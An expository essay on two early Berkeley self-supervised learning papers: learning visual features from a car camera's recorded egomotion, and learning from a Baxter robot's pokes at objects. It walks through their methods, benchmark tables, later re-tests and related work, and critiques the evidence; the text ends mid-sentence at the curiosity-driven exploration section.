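# Learning to See by Moving and Learning to Poke by Poking: two early papers behind Jitendra Malik's case for sensorimotor learning

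## Why researchers looked for a way to learn vision without labels

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, published two papers on teaching computers to see without telling them what they were looking at. In *Learning to See by Moving*, Agrawal, Carreira and Malik (2015) trained a neural network to work out how a camera had moved between two photographs. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) trained a network on a robot's pokes at objects on a table. They presented the first paper at the International Conference on Computer Vision and the second at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. Pulkit Agrawal is first author of both. He shares equal credit on the second with Ashvin Nair, and the other authors are Pieter Abbeel, Jitendra Malik and Sergey Levine.

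Malik has taught at Berkeley since 1986 and is one of the most influential researchers in computer vision, which builds programs to interpret images. His group developed methods for dividing a picture into regions and, in the 2010s, for detecting objects. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 2019.

### How networks learned features in 2015

Most vision systems of the time started from ImageNet, a collection of more than 15 million web photographs. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had sorted them into about 22,000 categories. A yearly contest used a subset with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and in 2012 a neural network later called AlexNet, after Alex Krizhevsky, won it. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper)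 reported that the winning entry's top five answers left out the right category for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides 96 small filters, each 11 pixels square, across the image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. Each of the next four layers applies its own filters to the output of the layer before it. The last three layers combine the results into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The filters start as random numbers. Training nudges them, along with the rest of the network's 60 million adjustable numbers, in whatever direction makes the correct label more probable.

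The network's features are the numbers it computes between the pixels and the answer. AlexNet's last layer before the answer computes 4,096 of them for each image. Krizhevsky and colleagues searched for the training photographs whose features were closest to those of a test photograph. For a photograph of an elephant, the search returned other elephants in a variety of poses, although the photographs had little in common pixel by pixel.

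Good features reduce the number of labels a program needs. A program that starts from raw pixels needs many labelled images of elephants to learn that the side view and the front view belong together. If the features already place those images close together, a handful of labels is enough to show where the group ends. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) tested this in *DeCAF*. They kept an ImageNet-trained network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its features, using a different collection of about a hundred object categories. Accuracy was 33.0% with one labelled example per category, compared with about 1% for random guessing, and 86.9% with thirty.

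It usually pays to go on training the network too. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, a team that included Malik, did this for object detection, the task of drawing a box round each object in a picture and naming it. Labelled boxes were scarce. The team therefore trained the network on ImageNet first, which is pretraining. They then removed its final 1,000-way layer, attached a new one for the 20 categories of a detection benchmark called PASCAL VOC, and continued training on the boxes at a tenth of the original learning rate, so as not to wipe out what the network had already learned. That second stage is fine-tuning. On the 2010 version of the benchmark their system scored about 54, against 33 for a highly tuned system with hand-designed features. (The score, mean average precision, runs from 0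 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding the objects without raising false alarms.)

How many labels does the recipe save? Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, trained the same detector with and without ImageNet, on a smaller and a larger set of boxes, and scored it on the 2007 benchmark:

| Labelled boxes | Training from a random start | ImageNet pretraining, then fine-tuning |
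|---|---|---|
| about 13,000 | 40.7 | 54.1 |
| about 37,000 | 52.3 | 59.2 |

Pretraining raised the score slightly more than nearly tripling the number of boxes did, and it still helped after the tripling. By March 2015, researchers had widely adopted pretraining for detection, segmentation and visual tracking, among other tasks, according to *BoxSup*, a paper on labelling images pixel by pixel.

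The saving depended on 1.2 million ImageNet labels that somebody had already paid for. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, pointed out that human labelling in this way could never keep up with the hundreds of billions of images on the internet.

Agrawal, Carreira and Malik instead asked whether object recognition was special as a training task, or whether another signal could produce equally useful features. People also use vision to understand the layout of a room and walk through it, and animals learn to see without a million labels. They considered features useful if they served several visual tasks and let a system learn a new task from a few labelled examples. Learning a new task would therefore still require some labels, but they questioned whether the huge labelled set used for pretraining was necessary. Agrawal and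 Malik were well placed to ask this because Malik had helped establish the practice of pretraining on ImageNet and both had measured how well it worked.

### Why unlabelled photographs had not been enough

Unlabelled photographs cost almost nothing, and researchers had tried for decades to learn from them, with poor results. Agrawal and colleagues wrote in 2015 that unsupervised methods, which use no labels, were absent from applications to complex real photographs.

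Part of the trouble is deciding what to train for. With labels there is a right answer and the network can move towards it. Without them the programmer has to pick some other quantity to minimise, and it is far from obvious which quantity would lead a network to represent objects when nothing in the data marks the objects out. The most common pick was reconstruction. An autoencoder squeezes an image x into a code and rebuilds the image from the code, and training shrinks the difference between the original and the copy. In its simplest form the quantity to minimise is

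‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖²,

where W₁ holds the weights that produce the code and W₂ the weights that turn it back into pixels. Every pixel counts equally in that sum, so a lawn can easily matter more than the dog on it. Doersch and colleagues thought that random texture of this kind was where reconstruction methods struggled. Krizhevsky and colleagues made a related complaint: a search that uses autoencoders on raw pixels tends to return pictures with similar patterns of edges, whether or not they show similar things.

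Learning without labels had worked better for text. A program trained to predict the words around a given word learns a good numerical description of that word. Predicting pixels is harder because a vocabulary is finite, while pictures of a single cat can vary endlessly. A network that correctly predicted that the missing part of a picture contained a cat would still get nearly every pixel wrong.

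The best-known attempt to do better relied on a huge amount of computation. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, observed that most earlier methods had learned only detectors for edges and blobs, and suspected that small models and small datasets were partly to blame. They trained an autoencoder with a billion connections on 10 million frames from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processor cores for three days. One unit in the trained network responded to faces. It told faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cat faces and to human bodies. When the team removed the frames in which a face detector had found a face and trained again, the best unit's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the faces in the videos had helped the network learn to detect them.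 The method worked, but it took a discouraging amount of computation, more than a million core-hours for three kinds of object.

### Questions that come with their own answers

Self-supervision addresses the problem of what to train for by giving the network a task whose answers are already in the data or in the agent's own sensors, so no person has to supply them. The task itself may be of no interest, but it is chosen because a network can do it well only by computing features that are useful for other tasks.

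In a simple example from Doersch and colleagues, a program cuts a square patch out of a photograph, then a second patch from one of the eight positions around it: above, below, left, right or at a corner. The network has to predict from the two patches which position the second came from. The program already has the correct answer because it cut the patches. If the first patch shows a cat's eyes and the second an ear, the task is much easier for a network that has learned something about what cats look like.

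The features also helped with object detection. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a detector with this pretraining scored 46.3, against 39.8 for the same network from a random start and 54.2 with ImageNet pretraining. This pretraining used no labels, yet it gave a little under half the improvement that ImageNet pretraining did.

The team had to design the task carefully, because a network will use any shortcut in the data. Lines and textures that run from one patch into the next would reveal the position, so the team left a gap between patches and shifted each one at random by a few pixels. Even then, the network sometimes solved the task without using the patches' content. Camera lenses bend different colours by slightly different amounts, and the network could use the resulting colour fringes to work out where in the photograph a patch had been. The team had to discard colour information to prevent this.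 In any self-supervised task, a network can get the right answer without learning anything about objects.

### What a moving body already knows

Like cutting up photographs, having a body can provide answers to learn from without human labeling. When an animal turns its head, the image on its retina changes, and the animal also senses the turn separately. The vestibular system in the inner ear senses orientation, and the brain has access to information about the eye movements it has made. A robot similarly has at least a rough record of the motor commands it issued, and it can carry gyroscopes and accelerometers that measure the resulting motion. This motion of the observer is called egomotion. For a network that receives images, it amounts to the change in the camera's position and direction from one image to the next.

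So the agent can try to work out from two views how it moved between them, then check its answer against a source other than its eyes. Agrawal and colleagues expected this task to teach useful visual features because it requires finding the same things in both views. Engineers had earlier designed features by hand for that kind of matching, and those features had also turned out to be good for recognising objects.

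Acting on objects also provides training data without labels. A robot that pushes a bottle can record the push and take pictures before and after it. Together, these form a training example of how the world responds to an action. Learning to Poke by Poking, the 2016 paper, uses examples of this kind.

The idea that seeing and moving belong together is much older than either paper. *Learning to See by Moving* (2015) opens with a line credited to the psychologist J. J. Gibson: "We move in order to see and we see in order to move". Gibson (1979) described natural vision as looking around, walking up to whatever is interesting and going round it to see it from all sides, as people do when nothing constrains them. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of the same book, he went further and proposed that to perceive the surfaces around us is to perceive what they afford, meaning what they offer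 an animal for its purposes. These ideas did not include a method for training a network, and Agrawal, Carreira and Malik noted that such theories had a long history but that hardly anyone had turned them into working models.

The 2016 paper looks to child development. The psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser published an article in 2005 with the subtitle "Six Lessons from Babies", addressed to people who want to build intelligent machines. Smith and Gasser, in *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, start from the embodiment hypothesis, the view that intelligence arises from an agent's interaction with its environment through sensing and acting. Their lessons are these:

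1. **Be multimodal.** Babies see, touch and hear the same event at once, and the senses teach one another without a teacher. Eight-month-olds who had transparent buckets to play with at home could, a month later, find the opening in a transparent box and take out a toy. Babies who had played with opaque buckets could not.
2. **Be incremental.** Abilities arrive in an order, and each one changes what the baby can learn next. Babies of eight to ten months often look for a hidden toy where they last found it, even after watching someone hide it elsewhere. They stop when they start to get about by themselves, and researchers brought the change forward by putting younger babies in walkers.
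3. **Be physical.** Some knowledge can stay in the world. Toddlers attach a new word to an object by remembering where the object was, even if the table is empty when they hear the word.
4. **Explore.** Babies move without any goal and so discover both problems and solutions. If a ribbon ties a three-month-old's ankles to a hanging mobile, the baby learns within minutes that kicking moves it, and kicks more.
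5. **Be social.** Parents imitate a baby's sounds and build on them, which gives the baby a pattern to follow.
6. **Learn a language.** Words are arbitrary symbols, and Smith and Gasser think that this helps children to form more abstract categories than their senses alone would give them.

Agrawal, Nair and colleagues cite the article for the fourth lesson. Infants spend years playing with objects, seemingly at random, and one hypothesis is that they learn from this play a model of how their actions move things, which they can later use to plan. The first lesson is close to the idea behind the 2015 paper, where a sense of motion supplies the answers that vision learns from. Neither experiment includes a counterpart to parents or language. The article's evidence comes from children, so it can suggest a way to build a machine but can't show that it is the only way.

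The baby with the ribbon also does its own kicking, whereas the 2015 network did not control the movement it learned from. In the 2015 experiments on real scenes, the network trained on recordings from a camera on a car that somebody else drove. The 2016 robot carried out the pokes itself.

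## Learning from the recorded motion of a car

The 2015 network takes two images and predicts how the camera moved between them. Each image passes through its own convolutional network, and these two networks have the same layers and share one set of weights. A smaller network on top predicts the motion from both images' features. After training, Agrawal and colleagues discard the top network and keep one of the two identical networks to compute features of single images for other tasks.

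A single photograph holds almost no information about where the camera went next, so the top network has to compare the two images. Suppose a lamp post stands close to the camera and a church tower far behind it. If the camera turns left, both shift to the right by about the same amount. If it slides left instead, the post shifts a lot and the tower hardly at all. To tell a turn from a slide, the top network needs features that identify the post and the tower as the same objects in both images, despite the change of view. This was only an intuition, and it left open whether features good for matching would also be good for recognising things.

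### A first test on handwritten digits

The team began with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, where they could produce the motion themselves. They used software to make two copies of a digit and to shift and rotate each at random. They then trained the network to predict how the second copy had moved relative to the first.

Say the second copy is off by +2 pixels horizontally and −1 vertically, and turned by 14 degrees. Shifts were whole numbers from −3 to 3, so the network chooses among seven classes for each direction. Here the right answers are the sixth class and the third. Turns ran from −30 to 30 degrees in 20 bins of 3 degrees, and 14 degrees falls in the fifteenth. The network gives every class a probability, and training minimises

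L = −ln p(horizontal = +2) − ln p(vertical = −1) − ln p(turn = 12° to 15°).

A network that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of 2 ln 7 + ln 20, or about 6.9 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), while one that is certain and correct has a loss of zero.

The main rival was slow feature analysis, which learns from video without knowing how the camera moved. The idea is that pixels change quickly while the things in view do not, so useful features should change slowly. Training pulls the features of neighbouring frames together and pushes those of distant frames apart. Jayaraman and Grauman (2015), in *Learning image representations tied to ego-motion*, give the usual contrastive loss for this, which comes to

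L = D if |t₁ − t₂| ≤ T,
L = max(0, m − D) if |t₁ − t₂| > T,

where D is the distance between the two frames' features, t₁ and t₂ are their times, T is the cut-off for being neighbours and m is the distance beyond which the pushing stops. Agrawal and colleagues print the second line as 1 − max(0, m − D). That looks like a slip, because minimising it would pull distant frames together as well, and a network could then do best by giving every image identical features.

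The team trained the network on 5 million pairs, then froze the twin and used labelled digits to train a small classifier on top of it. The table gives the percentage of test digits each method misclassified.

| Labelled digits | Random start | Autoencoder | Slow features | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 24.1 | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 300 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
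| 10,000 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

With 100 labels, motion training cut the error by more than half. Digits are an easy test, though, because each image holds one object on a blank background and nothing else moves.

### Twenty thousand frames of street

For real scenes, Learning to See by Moving used KITTI, a public dataset recorded by a car driving through Karlsruhe with cameras and motion sensors. Nine of its 11 short trips supplied 20,501 training images. A car mostly moves forward, drifts sideways and turns, so the network predicted only those three motions, each divided into 20 bins. The two frames in a pair were at most seven frames apart, so their views overlapped.

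A second network learned from about 130,000 pairs of Google Street View images of San Francisco, drawn from about 17,000 distinct images. It predicted all six dimensions of camera motion, three of position and three of rotation. It did worse than the KITTI network at recognising scenes, so the team used the KITTI network for most of the later tests.

The twin networks had the same design as AlexNet's first five layers. Most of the filters in their first layer learned to respond to colour, and only some to edges. Colour is useful for matching two frames of the same street, but much less useful for telling whether something is a car.

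For comparison, the team trained AlexNet on 20,000 labelled ImageNet photographs, 20 per category, so that both networks learned from about the same number of images. They also used a version trained on a million. The first test was SUN, a collection of scenes in 397 categories, from indoor rooms to landscapes. The team trained a simple classifier on the features of one layer at a time, using 20 labelled images per category. Random guessing would score about 0.25%.

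| Pretraining | Images | Accuracy from layer 2 (%) | Accuracy from layer 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, KITTI | 20,501 | 12.2 | 12.4 |
| Motion, San Francisco | about 18,000 | 11.6 | 9.1 |
| Slow features, KITTI | 20,501 | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Labels | 20,000 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Labels | 1 million | 22.2 | 33.3 |

The second test was recognising ImageNet's 1,000 categories from a few labelled images of each. With 20 images per category, the motion-trained network had the right answer among its top five for 15.8% of test images, compared with 14.1% from a random start and 14.9% with slow features. With one image per category, motion training roughly doubled the accuracy of a random start, but only from 1.1% to 2.3%. Slow features reached 1.5%.

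Keypoint matching needed no further training. A keypoint is a spot on an object, such as the tip of an aeroplane's left wing. The program takes the features at that spot in one photograph and searches a photograph of a different aeroplane for the spot with the most similar features. The motion-trained network made smaller errors than networks trained on 20,000 or 100,000 labelled images, and only the network trained on a million did better.

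The last test was visual odometry, which means estimating a camera's motion from its images. The team fine-tuned each network on the San Francisco pairs and measured how often it chose the right bin. Agrawal and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent:

| Pretraining | Sideways | Vertical | Forward | Rotation 1 | Rotation 2 | Rotation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion, KITTI | 43.4 | 57.9 | 40.2 | 48.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 |
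| Motion, San Francisco | 40.2 | 58.2 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 44.8 | 40.5 |
| Labels, 1 million | 41.8 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 46.0 | 44.5 | 40.5 |

### Does motion really compare favourably with labels?

Agrawal and colleagues concluded that, for the same number of training images, features learned from motion "compare favourably" with features learned from labels. The results support this, but the comparison used 20,000 labelled photographs, far too few for a network as large as AlexNet to learn well from. In the scene test, the network trained on 20,000 labels scored no better from its fifth layer than from its second, so the deeper layers had added nothing. With a million labels, they added 11 points. The motion-trained network also showed no improvement in its deeper layers. The near-tie at 12.4% and 12.5% is therefore between two networks that had learned little beyond their early layers. An older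 method with hand-designed features scored 16.0% on the same test.

Matching keypoints better than the AlexNet trained on 20,000 labels is similarly weak evidence, because an AlexNet with random weights did so too. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that so few examples had taught the 20,000-label network only the coarse overall look of objects. Beating the network trained on 100,000 labels is more impressive, and I see nothing in the data that would explain it away. However, SIFT, a hand-designed method for matching points, did as well as the network trained on a million labels.

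Odometry nearly repeats the pretraining task in a different city. The KITTI network led the million-label network on four of the six measures, by 2.4 points at most, and trailed on the other two. The million-label network came surprisingly close, given that it had not been trained to estimate motion before fine-tuning.

The motion-trained network was also at a disadvantage because its training images were less varied. Successive frames of a street look much alike, and the footage had no indoor scenes, whereas the 20,000 ImageNet photographs covered 1,000 categories. Agrawal and colleagues expected more varied footage to give better features, but they could not test this because no public dataset with recorded egomotion was close to ImageNet's size. This leaves open what motion training could do at scale.

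### The re-tests on PASCAL

Other researchers soon tried the features on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, which has far more labels per category than the tests above. Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues (2015), in *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, fine-tuned networks from various starting points. They also devised a way of rescaling a network's weights so that all its layers learn at about the same rate, without changing what the network computes. Their scores are mean average precision, for naming the objects in an image (classification) and for locating them too (detection):

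| Starting point | Classification | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random, tuned by hand | 53.4 | 41.3 |
| Random, rescaled | 53.3 | 43.4 |
| Egomotion | 52.9 | 41.8 |
| Egomotion, rescaled | 54.2 | 43.9 |
| Common image patterns, rescaled | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| Patch positions, rescaled | 65.3 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet labels | 78.2 | 56.8 |

In like-for-like comparisons, egomotion pretraining improved on a random start by less than a point, while pretraining with ImageNet labels improved on it by 13 to 25 points. The row for common image patterns comes from a procedure that sets the filters to patterns that recur in 160 images. This procedure took 54 seconds and worked better than egomotion pretraining, which took ten hours.

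Pathak and colleagues (2016) trained networks to fill in missing parts of pictures. *Context Encoders*, their paper, reports the same 52.9 and 41.8 for egomotion, and 53.3 and 43.4 for a random start. All four figures exactly match the earlier paper's, but the random start matches its rescaled version and the egomotion network matches its unrescaled one, which makes egomotion look worse than no pretraining. The two papers probably report one set of measurements, so they should not count as two separate failures.

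Krähenbühl and colleagues thought that learning from egomotion helped so little because egomotion seldom correlates with the information that recognition needs. A car can make the same left turn past a bakery or a bank, and a network can measure the turn by matching corners and patches of colour without knowing what they belong to. Agrawal and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They pointed out that seeing one car from many sides may not be enough to learn that different cars belong to the same category, and proposed giving the agent an occasional label as it learned.

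The narrow footage could also be to blame. Wang and Gupta's method, which tracks moving objects in YouTube videos, scored 62.8 and 47.4 in the same re-test without rescaling, but it changed both the signal and the footage, so the comparison can't show which mattered. More recently, *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) uses the outlines of separately moving things in video to teach a network which pixels belong to the same object, and lists egomotion among the early approaches.

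### A second method from the same year

Jayaraman and Grauman, at the University of Texas at Austin, presented their own egomotion method at the same 2015 conference. It runs in the opposite direction. The Berkeley network starts from two images and works out the motion; theirs starts from one image's features and the motion, and has to arrive at the features of the second image. In symbols,

z(gx) ≈ M_g z(x),

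where x is an image, gx is the view after the motion g, z gives an image's features and M_g is a matrix that the network learns for that motion. Features with this property are called equivariant: they change, but predictably. The matrices also combine. If M_r stands for a turn to the right and M_u for a tilt upwards, M_r M_u gives the diagonal movement, even if the network never trained on it.

A network could satisfy the equation trivially by setting all features and matrices to zero, so training also penalises a matrix that brings the wrong pairs of images together. The two researchers sorted KITTI's motions into going forward, turning left and turning right, and trained the network on the equivariance task and on labelled scenes together. With six labelled images for each SUN category, accuracy was 0.70% from labels alone, 1.21% with the better of two slow-feature methods and 1.31% with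 equivariance. Combining equivariance with slowness raised accuracy to 1.58%, so the two ideas are partly complementary. All these scores are very low, and the images were grey and only 32 pixels across.

Jayaraman and Grauman later scaled their network up to full-size images and compared it with the Berkeley one. After fine-tuning, their network scored 41.7 on PASCAL 2007 and 40.7 on PASCAL 2012, while the Berkeley network scored 42.4 and 40.2. The two methods used a car's motion differently but produced features of almost the same quality. This suggests to me that the signal or the footage limited the results more than the details of either method did.

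### Head movements as a training signal

Researchers still train models on egomotion, now using cameras worn by people. In *ActiveMimic*, Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) observed that people constantly shift their viewpoint as they work with their hands, and that robot training usually treats the resulting camera motion as noise. They trained a model on about ten hours of video from body-worn cameras to predict, from the current view, how the camera and both wrists would move next. Then they fine-tuned it on demonstrations by a human-operated robot.

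The robot succeeded in 89% to 93% of trials on each of four tasks, such as turning its head to find a yogurt and then grasping it. An otherwise identical model that had learned only from the wrists did worse on all four, which is good evidence that learning from the camera's motion helped. The lead over π₀, a model pretrained on robot data, was much smaller, at three more successes in 81 trials of restocking a shelf and two more in 36 trials of finding the yogurt.

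The work by Lin and colleagues differs considerably from the 2015 experiment. They had no motion sensor and estimated the camera's path from the video itself. They also started with a pretrained vision-language model, so egomotion added to features the model already had. Sensor readings can also help as an input alongside the images. When researchers removed them from the system in *Feeling the Space* (2026), which answers questions about three-dimensional scenes, its accuracy fell by 3.9% on one benchmark and 2.6% on another.

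### Who was driving

The people in those videos moved their heads for a reason, but the KITTI driver's reasons for moving had nothing to do with teaching a network to see. The driver kept to the road, and the camera faced forward. Unlike Gibson's observer, the 2015 network could not go around an interesting object or return to something it had got wrong.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether this kind of control affects how an animal's vision develops. Jayaraman and Grauman recount that Held and Hein put pairs of kittens, which otherwise lived in the dark, in a carousel. One kitten walked freely, and its movements carried the other along in a basket, so both had the same visual experience. Only the kitten that walked developed normal vision.

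Jayaraman and Grauman liken ordinary learning from video to the passenger kitten, and their own method to the walking one, because their method connects what the camera records with how the observer moves. I think this comparison is too generous to both of the 2015 methods. A kitten in a basket can presumably feel the basket turn, but it plays no part in causing the turn, just as a network trained on KITTI plays no part in causing the car's motion. But the experiment doesn't show that such a network must fail, because Held and Hein were studying how animals come to guide their movements by sight, and a network can sort photographs without having a body to guide.

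Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that their data came from passive recording, and suggested letting the agent decide how to explore. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) does this in simulation. Its agent receives an image, chooses a movement, receives the next image and trains on the result. It also learns to choose movements that yield useful data for its visual model. The first scenes contain no objects, so every change in the view comes from the agent's own motion.

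## Learning from a robot's own pokes

For the 2016 experiment, Agrawal and colleagues placed a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, in front of a table. Over more than 400 hours, it poked 16 objects more than 100,000 times in total, and a camera took a picture before and after each poke.

Random pokes over the whole table would mostly have hit air, so the team used a Kinect, a camera that also measures depth, to find the objects' surfaces. The program picked a random point on a surface, then a random direction and length, and the robot's finger moved in a straight line through that point at a fixed height. The team used the depth readings only to aim the pokes. The network learned from ordinary images, with no information about the objects' positions, shapes or weights.

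A physics simulator can calculate what a poke will do, but it needs each object's mass, friction and points of contact, which are hard to estimate from a picture. Agrawal and colleagues preferred what psychologists call intuitive physics, a rough sense of how things behave that comes from experience. A person can tell by looking that a feather will fall more slowly than a stone, without working out the air resistance. Small errors hardly matter when rearranging objects or folding clothes, so they argued that a rough model that works in many conditions may be more useful than a precise one that fails easily. They did not measure whether their model was more robust.

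### Predicting the poke and predicting its result

The network contains two models. The forward model takes the state before a poke and the poke itself, and predicts the state afterwards. The inverse model takes the states before and after, and predicts the poke:

x̂ₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ, uₜ)  (forward)
ûₜ = G(xₜ, xₜ₊₁)  (inverse)

Here xₜ and xₜ₊₁ are the states before and after the poke uₜ, and a hat marks a prediction. The inverse model has the same basic design as the 2015 network, but it predicts a poke instead of a camera's motion.

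The inverse model is convenient because its output is an action the robot can carry out. But several actions can produce the same change. For example, a short poke that starts close to a bottle and a longer one that starts further away may both move it a little to the right. A network that predicted a single length would tend towards the average of the two, which could be wrong for both. The team therefore divided the pokes into bins, using a 20 × 20 grid of locations, 36 angles and 11 lengths, the last of which means "no poke". The network predicts a probability for each bin, so it can rate two quite different pokes as likely.

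The forward model avoids this ambiguity, since a given poke in a given situation has one result, apart from some noise. But it faces the familiar difficulty of predicting pixels. When a glass jar falls off a table, it is easy to predict that it will break but hopeless to predict what each piece will look like. Predicting features would be better, since they can leave out such detail.

If the network learns those features only by making the forward model's predictions more accurate, it can set every feature to zero. The forward model can then predict zero every time with no error. Jayaraman and Grauman had to guard against the same problem, which researchers call feature collapse.

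Training the inverse model on the same features prevents it. If all the features were zero, the inverse model would receive the same input whatever the robot had done, and could only guess. With all bins equally common, its loss would be ln 400 + ln 36 + ln 11, or about 12 nats. To get below that, the features have to show something about where the object was and how it moved. The joint model therefore minimises

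L = L_inv + 0.1 L_fwd,

where L_inv adds up the losses for the poke's location, angle and length, and L_fwd is the total absolute difference between the predicted and actual features of the second image. The forward model helps in return, because it favours features that change predictably when the robot acts. This should make the inverse model less likely to rely on accidents of its training examples.

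### From a goal picture to a series of pokes

To give the robot a task, the team showed it a goal picture of how the table should look at the end. Suppose a Nutella bottle has to move from left to right, further than one poke could push it. The inverse model takes the current picture and the goal picture and predicts a poke. The robot makes the poke, the camera takes a new picture, and the model uses it with the same goal picture to predict the next poke. This repeats until the model predicts "no poke" or the robot has made ten pokes.

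The forward model shaped the features during training, but the robot doesn't use it in this procedure to predict what a poke will do.

The inverse model was trained only on pairs of images one poke apart, but the robot could also move objects to more distant goals. These objects included a red cup whose shape differed from anything in training, with other objects on the table. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that the network might be finding the object in each image and poking along the line between the two positions, which would work at any distance. They could not prove this, but images with similar features tended to show objects in similar places, even though the network had not been trained to locate objects.

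### How well the robot did

A simple program can also poke along a line. The team built one, called the blob model, as a baseline. It uses stored templates to find the object in both pictures, then calculates a poke from the difference in position, ignoring the object's shape.

An object's shape affects how a poke changes its pose, the direction in which it points. To move a bottle forward without turning it, a robot should poke towards its centre, but to do the same with a hammer, it should poke where the head meets the handle. In a test with nearby goals and a single poke, the joint model and a version trained without the forward model both left smaller pose errors than the blob model, so their features must have held some information about shape.

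Over long distances, the joint model got objects closer to the goal than the inverse-only model did, but it only matched the blob model. Agrawal and colleagues were not surprised, since a series of inaccurate pokes in roughly the right direction will eventually get an object to the goal by a zigzag path. The blob model did as well with a template detector and some arithmetic as the joint model did after training on 100,000 pokes, though the detector was given templates of the objects, while the network had to learn to find them. An earlier draft of the paper reported a win over a location-only baseline, but that baseline always poked 3 cm and stopped after five pokes.

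The team tested the forward model's contribution more closely in a simulation with one rectangle. Training pokes moved the rectangle by at most 5 pixels, and the tests required moves of up to 30. With 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, the joint model got closer to the goal in fewer pokes than the inverse-only model. The two did equally well with 100,000. The forward model seems to make up for a shortage of data. It still helped the real robot, which had about 100,000 pokes, presumably because 16 real objects are harder to learn about than one rectangle.

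Some failures came from the way the robot chose its pokes. When an obstacle stood between an object and its goal, the robot pushed the object straight ahead and took the obstacle along with it. It didn't go round because that would have meant first moving the object away from the goal, and the inverse model aims each poke directly at the goal. The robot also had trouble knowing when to stop. In the draft's experiments, errors fell considerably when the team let it make all ten pokes and scored the best position it had reached. The published paper calls the robot's control of pose "not satisfactory", although it was better than the blob model's, and suggests smaller, continuous pushes. In *Computational Sensorimotor Learning*, the thesis he wrote under Malik, Agrawal (2018) was dissatisfied with using forward models only to improve features, because they could let a robot plan several steps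 ahead.

### What poking adds to watching

The car's motion in the 2015 experiment changed the camera's view but not the street, so the network could not learn what happens to a bottle when something hits it. The poking robot did change the scene. It chose the direction and length of each poke at random rather than to suit the object, so if a hammer consistently spins after some pokes and slides after others, the pokes are probably the cause. A film of a skilled person tidying a table would show less about the effects of poking, because the person would avoid the pokes that go wrong.

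This advantage comes from random actions and an exact record of them, so a second network could learn the same things by training on the stored pictures and pokes, without ever controlling an arm.

The earlier draft did include a test of whether letting the robot choose its own pokes helps it learn. The robot picked one of its last ten images as a goal, made the poke that its current model predicted would reach it, and added the result to its training data. A model trained on 10,000 random pokes and 5,000 chosen ones did better than one trained on 15,000 random pokes. This is the project's most direct evidence that control over the data is useful, but it comes from early work with four objects. The published paper omits the test and lists better ways of collecting data as future work.

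The experiment also used only one robot, one table and one kind of action. The team never tested whether the features were useful for general vision, although Learning to See by Moving had included such tests on scenes and object categories.

### A robot that learned to recognise objects

A group at Carnegie Mellon University ran that test in the same year, also with a Baxter. Pinto, Gandhi and colleagues (2016), in *The Curious Robot*, trained one network on four kinds of data:

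- **Grasps** (40,287): the network predicts from an image whether a grip at a given angle will succeed. More than nine in ten of the attempts had failed.
- **Pushes** (5,472): it predicts the push from pictures before and after, like the inverse model at Berkeley.
- **Touches** (1,372): the robot presses down on an object, and the network predicts from an image how quickly the pressure builds up. It builds up more slowly on a plush toy than on a hardcover book.
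- **Pairs of views** (84,430): the network learns to give similar features to pictures of the same object from different sides.

The four tasks shared the lower layers of an AlexNet. Pinto and colleagues then used the network to classify images from three collections: household objects from ImageNet, a set of objects photographed at the University of Washington, and Caltech-256, which has a wider range of categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

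| Pretraining | Household | Washington | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 46.8 | 24.2 |
| Autoencoder on the robot's images | 29.6 | 65.7 | 28.0 |
| Robot tasks | 35.4 | 69.3 | 31.7 |
| ImageNet labels | 62.5 | 82.0 | 65.6 |

Features learned from physical interaction helped with recognition, with a gain of 10 points over no pretraining on household objects. But the autoencoder, which used only the robot's images, achieved about half of the gain on two of the collections and more than four-fifths on the Washington objects, so much of the benefit came from the images themselves. Pretraining with ImageNet labels still worked far better, although the household photographs came from ImageNet, which favours a network trained on it.

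The robot-trained network did better than the ImageNet network in one comparison. Given a picture of a Washington object, it found another picture of the same object on the first try 72.0% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the ImageNet network. With five tries, the ImageNet network was ahead, at 85.7% to 83.1%.

Pinto and colleagues also left out each task in turn. Leaving out grasping lowered accuracy most on all three collections. Leaving out pushing, the task closest to the Berkeley pokes, lowered accuracy on Caltech-256 by about 4 points but slightly raised it on the other two. There were only about 5,000 pushes, so this result is weak evidence of what a network might learn about recognition from 100,000 pokes, and nobody at Berkeley had checked.

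### Prediction errors as a reward

Agrawal soon found another use for the forward model. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, wanted an agent to explore a video game without being told what to aim for. They again trained an inverse and a forward model on shared features, but gave the agent a reward for the forward model's errors:

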